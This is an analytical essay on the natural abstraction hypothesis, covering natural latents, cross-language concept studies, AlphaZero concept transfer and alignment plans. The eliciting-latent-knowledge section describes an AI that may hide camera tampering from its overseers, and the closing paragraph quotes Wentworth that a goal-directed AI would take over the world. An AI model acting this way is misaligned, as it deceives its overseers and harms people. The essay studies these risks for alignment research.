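People who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin could still pick out the same birds as finches, so these results don't show that "finch" is an unnatural concept. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether various adjectives applied to the animals or politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Wentworth doesn't need to claim that facts about the world determine what is graceful.

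The study is a bigger problem for the confusion criterion, because if people can have measurably different concepts without noticing, a lack of confusion is weak evidence that they share one. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021), which is about how speakers coordinate without agreeing on concepts, raises doubts even about "spoon", a word that one philosopher had thought speakers understand in much the same way. The criterion can also exclude concepts that a defender of the hypothesis would presumably want to count as natural, such as "species" and "gene", whose meanings biologists have long disagreed about.

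The limited number of groups may not be evidence that people's views fall into distinct kinds. The model could only describe differences between people by sorting them into groups, so it might have divided a smooth range of views in the same way.

Comparisons between languages are more encouraging for Wentworth. In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars, and to judge how similar they were. Speakers of the three languages grouped the containers quite differently by name, but their judgements of similarity differed much less. Furniture names also vary between languages. English speakers distinguish a chair from a sofa by how many people it seats, whereas the Chinese word *yizi* refers to hard seats without upholstery. So people may see much the same similarities between objects even when their languages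 group those objects differently.

This fits Wentworth's view that a cluster can be real without a sharp edge, but it weakens his argument from word learning. A child who already has the right clusters still has to learn which containers the local word covers, and can't learn that from the containers alone. Human-compatibility is a claim about everyday language as well as thought, and the mismatch is greatest in language. *Centroid analysis* (2026) describes a much larger comparison, of 1,010 concepts in 41 languages, in which meanings differed between languages that were distant in geography, history and culture. However, researchers can't easily separate culture from environment in such comparisons, because people who live far apart also live among different things.

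### What would count as a counterexample?

Alfred Harwood, in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. He considers disagreements between minds that might refute the natural abstraction hypothesis, and finds that its defenders could explain away each one. If a system with a colour camera develops the concept "blue" and one with a black-and-white camera doesn't, defenders could attribute the difference to the cameras. If someone on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop, defenders could attribute that to the environment.

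To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood imagines a game in which a player moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white squares and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and another for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. With enough memory, a player could list the right action for every square and use no abstractions. If both players have to keep their programs short, Harwood expects the first to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". They see the same grid in the same way, so only their goals can explain the difference. He concludes that if the hypothesis covers only minds with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, it is close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

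The game is a weak model of the world, though. The squares start in a random pattern, so they contain no clusters for either player to discover, and any structure has to come from the goals. One commenter also pointed out that if both players used the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's actions.

Wentworth replied that minds need mostly the same environment for their concepts to converge, but not similar senses. The more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before their concepts converge. People can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, but they developed concepts of all three as their capabilities grew. Minds don't need similar goals or constraints either, and he said that if minds with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the standard results that would falsify the hypothesis. He added that the goals and environment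 have to reward fairly general abilities, and that the minds must actually acquire them. A narrower mind might use only some of the natural abstractions. A mind could also do without them, but it would need enormous resources, for example to simulate the world at the quantum level.

This is the best of Wentworth's replies, because he says what result would prove him wrong. He could still respond to any failure by saying that the system wasn't capable enough. Experimenters could prevent this by setting a standard of general ability in advance, such as success on many unrelated tasks, and examining a system's concepts only once it meets that standard.

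Researchers could test whether abstractions are discrete by training a series of capable systems in one environment with gradually different goals. Wentworth's view implies that the systems' concepts should jump between a few options, while the commenter's compression analogy implies that they should shift smoothly. Alex Altair, in discussion with Harwood, suggested a prediction between the two, that small changes in goals would change a system's abstractions only slightly and a large change in abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Harwood thought this was promising, but he had found no work that defined or measured differences in goals and in abstractions.

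## What would a match allow in translating between an AI's concepts and ours?

Two models can make the same predictions using different hidden variables, so you can't infer from an AI's good predictions that it has any concept you would recognise. The orbit model, for example, predicted well without using Newton's force. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem about which concepts two such models must have in common. If human concepts are natural abstractions in the sense the theorem requires, people could in principle find them even inside an AI that wasn't designed to think as we do.

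### The conditions for a guaranteed translation

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, and two parts of the world, X1 and X2. These could be the air at one end of a room and the air at the other. Each agent explains the two parts with a latent variable, a quantity the agent infers and doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the observables, meaning that they give every combination of X1 and X2 the same probability. They also assume mediation, which means that each agent's latent Λ accounts for everything X1 and X2 have to do with each other:

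P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

Once you know the room's temperature, learning how the molecules at one end are moving would give you almost no more information about how those at the other end are moving.

Alice wants to be sure she could calculate her latent from Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. She can be sure exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning you can work it out from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. Temperature also satisfies redundancy, because a thermometer gives nearly the same reading at either end. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

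When these conditions hold exactly, a short proof shows that they are enough. Alice's latent, R, is redundant, so R = f(X1) = g(X2) for some functions f and g. Bob's latent is a mediator, so X1 and X2 are independent given its value, and therefore f(X1) and g(X2) are too. But both equal R, so R is independent of itself given Bob's latent. This is possible only if R has just one possible value for each value of Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

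The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X1 as his latent, because once you know X1, learning X2 adds nothing to what you know about X1. He could also use X2. Alice's guarantee must hold in both cases, so she must be able to calculate her latent from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each can calculate the other's, so the two latents contain the same information even if the agents encode it differently.

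### Two worked examples

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate natural latents with a pair of drawings. One artist draws random green and purple lines. A second artist receives a copy with only the green lines and adds new purple ones. Let S be the green lines, A the first artist's purple lines and B the second artist's, all independent. The first picture is X1 = (S, A) and the second is X2 = (S, B). S is a natural latent because you can see the green lines in either picture, and once you know them, the rest of one picture doesn't help you predict the other.

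Suppose a person thinks about the pictures in terms of (S, A) and an AI thinks in terms of (S, B). Both latents satisfy mediation, and both agents make the same predictions. The person's concept of the green lines translates because S is part of the AI's latent, but their concept of the purple lines, A, doesn't translate at all. If A consisted of a thousand random bits, knowing the AI's latent would leave you uncertain about all of them. The AI could still look at the first picture and see the purple lines, but nothing in its latent stands for them.

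Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has a version that allows for approximation errors, which Wentworth and Lorell demonstrate with a coin. Its bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once you know it. The side that came up more often in the first batch is nearly redundant, because you can determine it exactly from the first batch and with an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits from the second.

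You can check that figure roughly by hand. The winner is in doubt only when the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the doubtful range covers about 6% of the possible biases. Within that range the uncertainty about the winner is about one bit, which averages to about 0.06 bits over all biases. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has an uncertainty about the winner of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. An agent that thinks in biases can therefore almost always answer a question from an agent that thinks in winners.

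The winning side isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't tell you whether heads won by 501 to 499 or by 990 to 10, which matters for predicting the second batch. But it still translates, so people's concept only needs to be redundant for them to get an answer from an AI, as long as the AI's latent satisfies mediation. A reader of the paper made this point, and Wentworth and Lorell accepted it. The same reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, such as whether a friend meant an apology.

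### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is conditional. It doesn't show that "tree" or "chair" is a natural latent, and that is the human-compatibility claim itself.

The theorem also doesn't show where natural latents exist. Wentworth and Lorell explain that three flips of a biased coin have none. A single flip is one bit, so anything you can learn from it is either trivial or equivalent to the flip, and one flip doesn't explain how the others are related. Two batches of 500 flips do have an approximate natural latent, the coin's bias. Similarly, you can't learn the general properties of dogs from one dog, which might have three legs, but you can learn them from any large random set of dogs. Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends on how you divide up the world. The theorem assumes that both agents can agree on a division, so it wouldn't apply to an AI that didn't already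 group dogs together.

Noise is another limit, because even a little of it is enough to rule out an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), a follow-up to this work, gives an example in which X2 is a copy of a random bit X1, except that one time in a hundred a fresh coin flip replaces the copy. The two bits still share about 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of values is now possible, so nothing informative can be read with certainty both from X1 alone and from X2 alone.

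*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) gives the unavoidable error for two measurements that follow a joint bell curve. If the measurements are nearly identical and a latent explains all of their correlation, each one alone misses about half a bit of information about the latent that the other would supply. Leaving some of the correlation unexplained can bring both errors down to about a fifth of a bit, but no lower. These errors are small when the measurements share a lot of information. For example, two good thermometers in one room agree on many bits, so half a bit affects only the last digit. For weakly related measurements, the missing information can exceed all the information they share.

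A more serious weakness is that the agents' predictions have to agree exactly. Wentworth and Lorell published a counterexample themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In it, a million random bits enter a channel. One agent is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy, and the other is almost certain that it is fresh noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2^50. They differ by only about 50 bits of KL divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, yet the first agent's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and the second's is empty.

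One reader replied that these agents really have very different beliefs about the world, and that people and AI systems are unlikely to differ this much. That seems right for everyday objects, since comparing a hundred bits of input with the output would show which agent was correct. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to construct latents that limits the mismatch, though the limit loosens as the number of variables grows.

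Finally, someone has to find out which word refers to which latent. For example, when two pistons, each containing its own gas, push against each other, their pressures are equal but their temperatures can differ. Pressure is therefore a natural latent across the pair, while the natural latent over separate regions of gas within one piston also includes temperature. So even a perfect catalogue of an AI's natural latents would have to specify which parts of the world each one was about.

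### Human concepts that aren't natural

If a human concept isn't natural, an AI may still represent it as a fact about people. A system that predicts recipes and court rulings will need some variable for what people call a vegetable. This is probably good enough for vegetables, because usage settles what counts as one, but it isn't good enough for concepts that people can apply wrongly.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looked fine. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere, and the problem is to get the AI to report it.

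Suppose the human and the AI each reason with a network of variables linked by cause and effect. The human has one variable for where a diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The AI instead has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. If you know both networks, translation is simple. You find the point that contains the diamond and check which of the human's values covers it. Ontology identification is the problem of finding such a translation without knowing how the AI's network is laid out.

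Suppose we train a reporter, an extra part of the AI that answers questions, on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator, which converts the AI's own picture of events into human terms, and the other the human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers when people are right, and the training rewards the simulator when people mislabel a scene. We need the reporter for cases like the tampered camera, where the two give different answers.

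Natural latents help with only part of this. They give a reason to expect that a direct translation exists if you could work out the diamond's presence from several parts of the vault. But if X1 and X2 are two stretches of video, you can learn from each only how the scene looks, and a good fake looks the same as a diamond. To use the theorem, you would have to choose parts of the world that a real diamond affects and a fake doesn't. Even then, training might not find the translation.

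### Concepts that an AI has and people lack

People don't use every natural abstraction, so a capable AI may have some that we lack, though we might be able to learn them. The best test so far comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters didn't have, then tried to teach the concepts to grandmasters.

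They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they looked for a simple direction that separated the activity along the program's preferred line of play from the activity along worse lines. They then kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept counted as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of it. It counted as novel if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from games between human grandmasters. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest.

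The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
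|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had originally wanted. The pawn's new position later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. In another puzzle on the same concept, a grandmaster called a plan useful but "not natural".

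Schut and colleagues reasonably call this encouraging result a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so the improvement could come partly from learning to expect strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility but think players this strong are less susceptible to it. They did make the comparison with the AI pupils, which improved much less when they trained on random positions. Because of the filtering, we also can't infer much from the scores about what share of AlphaZero's concepts a person could learn. Nobody checked whether these concepts were natural latents, or whether a different chess program would have them.

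Other chess research suggests that the concepts a program relies on most may be the hardest to translate. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. So finding a human concept somewhere in a network doesn't show that the network's decisions depend on it.

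### Choosing a goal from an AI's own concepts

Wentworth and Lorell want to use translation to give an AI its goal. Their plan, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, then look through them for a good alignment target, something it would be safe and desirable for the AI to pursue. The last step, "Retarget the Search", is to find the machinery the AI uses for planning and point it at that concept. If this worked, nobody would have to define the goal from scratch, because the AI would already have the concept.

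The plan works only if the AI has the right concept. One commenter objected that love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts for creatures with human minds but not for an AI, and human values were already a doubtful case. The commenter thought the target would have to be indirect, such as whatever people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. An AI is unlikely to form that concept unless someone teaches it, and even then the concept would be hard to connect to the AI's planning machinery.

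Another commenter doubted that minds have a separate slot for goals. Suppose a person on a desert island were edited to spend the next fifty years on one problem in number theory. They would eventually wonder why they were doing this, and their old habits and interests would return. Removing that question would be hard too, because a good mathematician has to keep asking which problems are worth pursuing. A third commenter pointed out that people can plan for goals quite different from their own, and that these plans aren't much worse than their usual ones. That is a good reason to think planning can be redirected briefly. But the proposal requires the new goal to last through everything the AI later learns, and the island example suggests that this is much harder.

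It is also unclear what an exact concept would contain. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2021 post, a reader distinguished between "strawberry" as a summary of what we know about strawberries and "strawberry" as a pointer to the real things, whatever we may later discover about them. An AI could produce an object that matched everything in the summary and still wasn't what we wanted. The pointer is harder to satisfy with the wrong object, but following it means relying on judgements that people haven't made yet.

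Wentworth was more hopeful about precision. He thought a good theory of abstraction could let someone specify "a strawberry on a plate" precisely enough that an AI pursuing it would produce a real strawberry on a real plate. But he warned that this wouldn't make the AI safe. It would be "perfectly happy to take over the world" to get the strawberry there, and to knock over vases on the way, because an exact definition of a strawberry doesn't cover the other things people care about.
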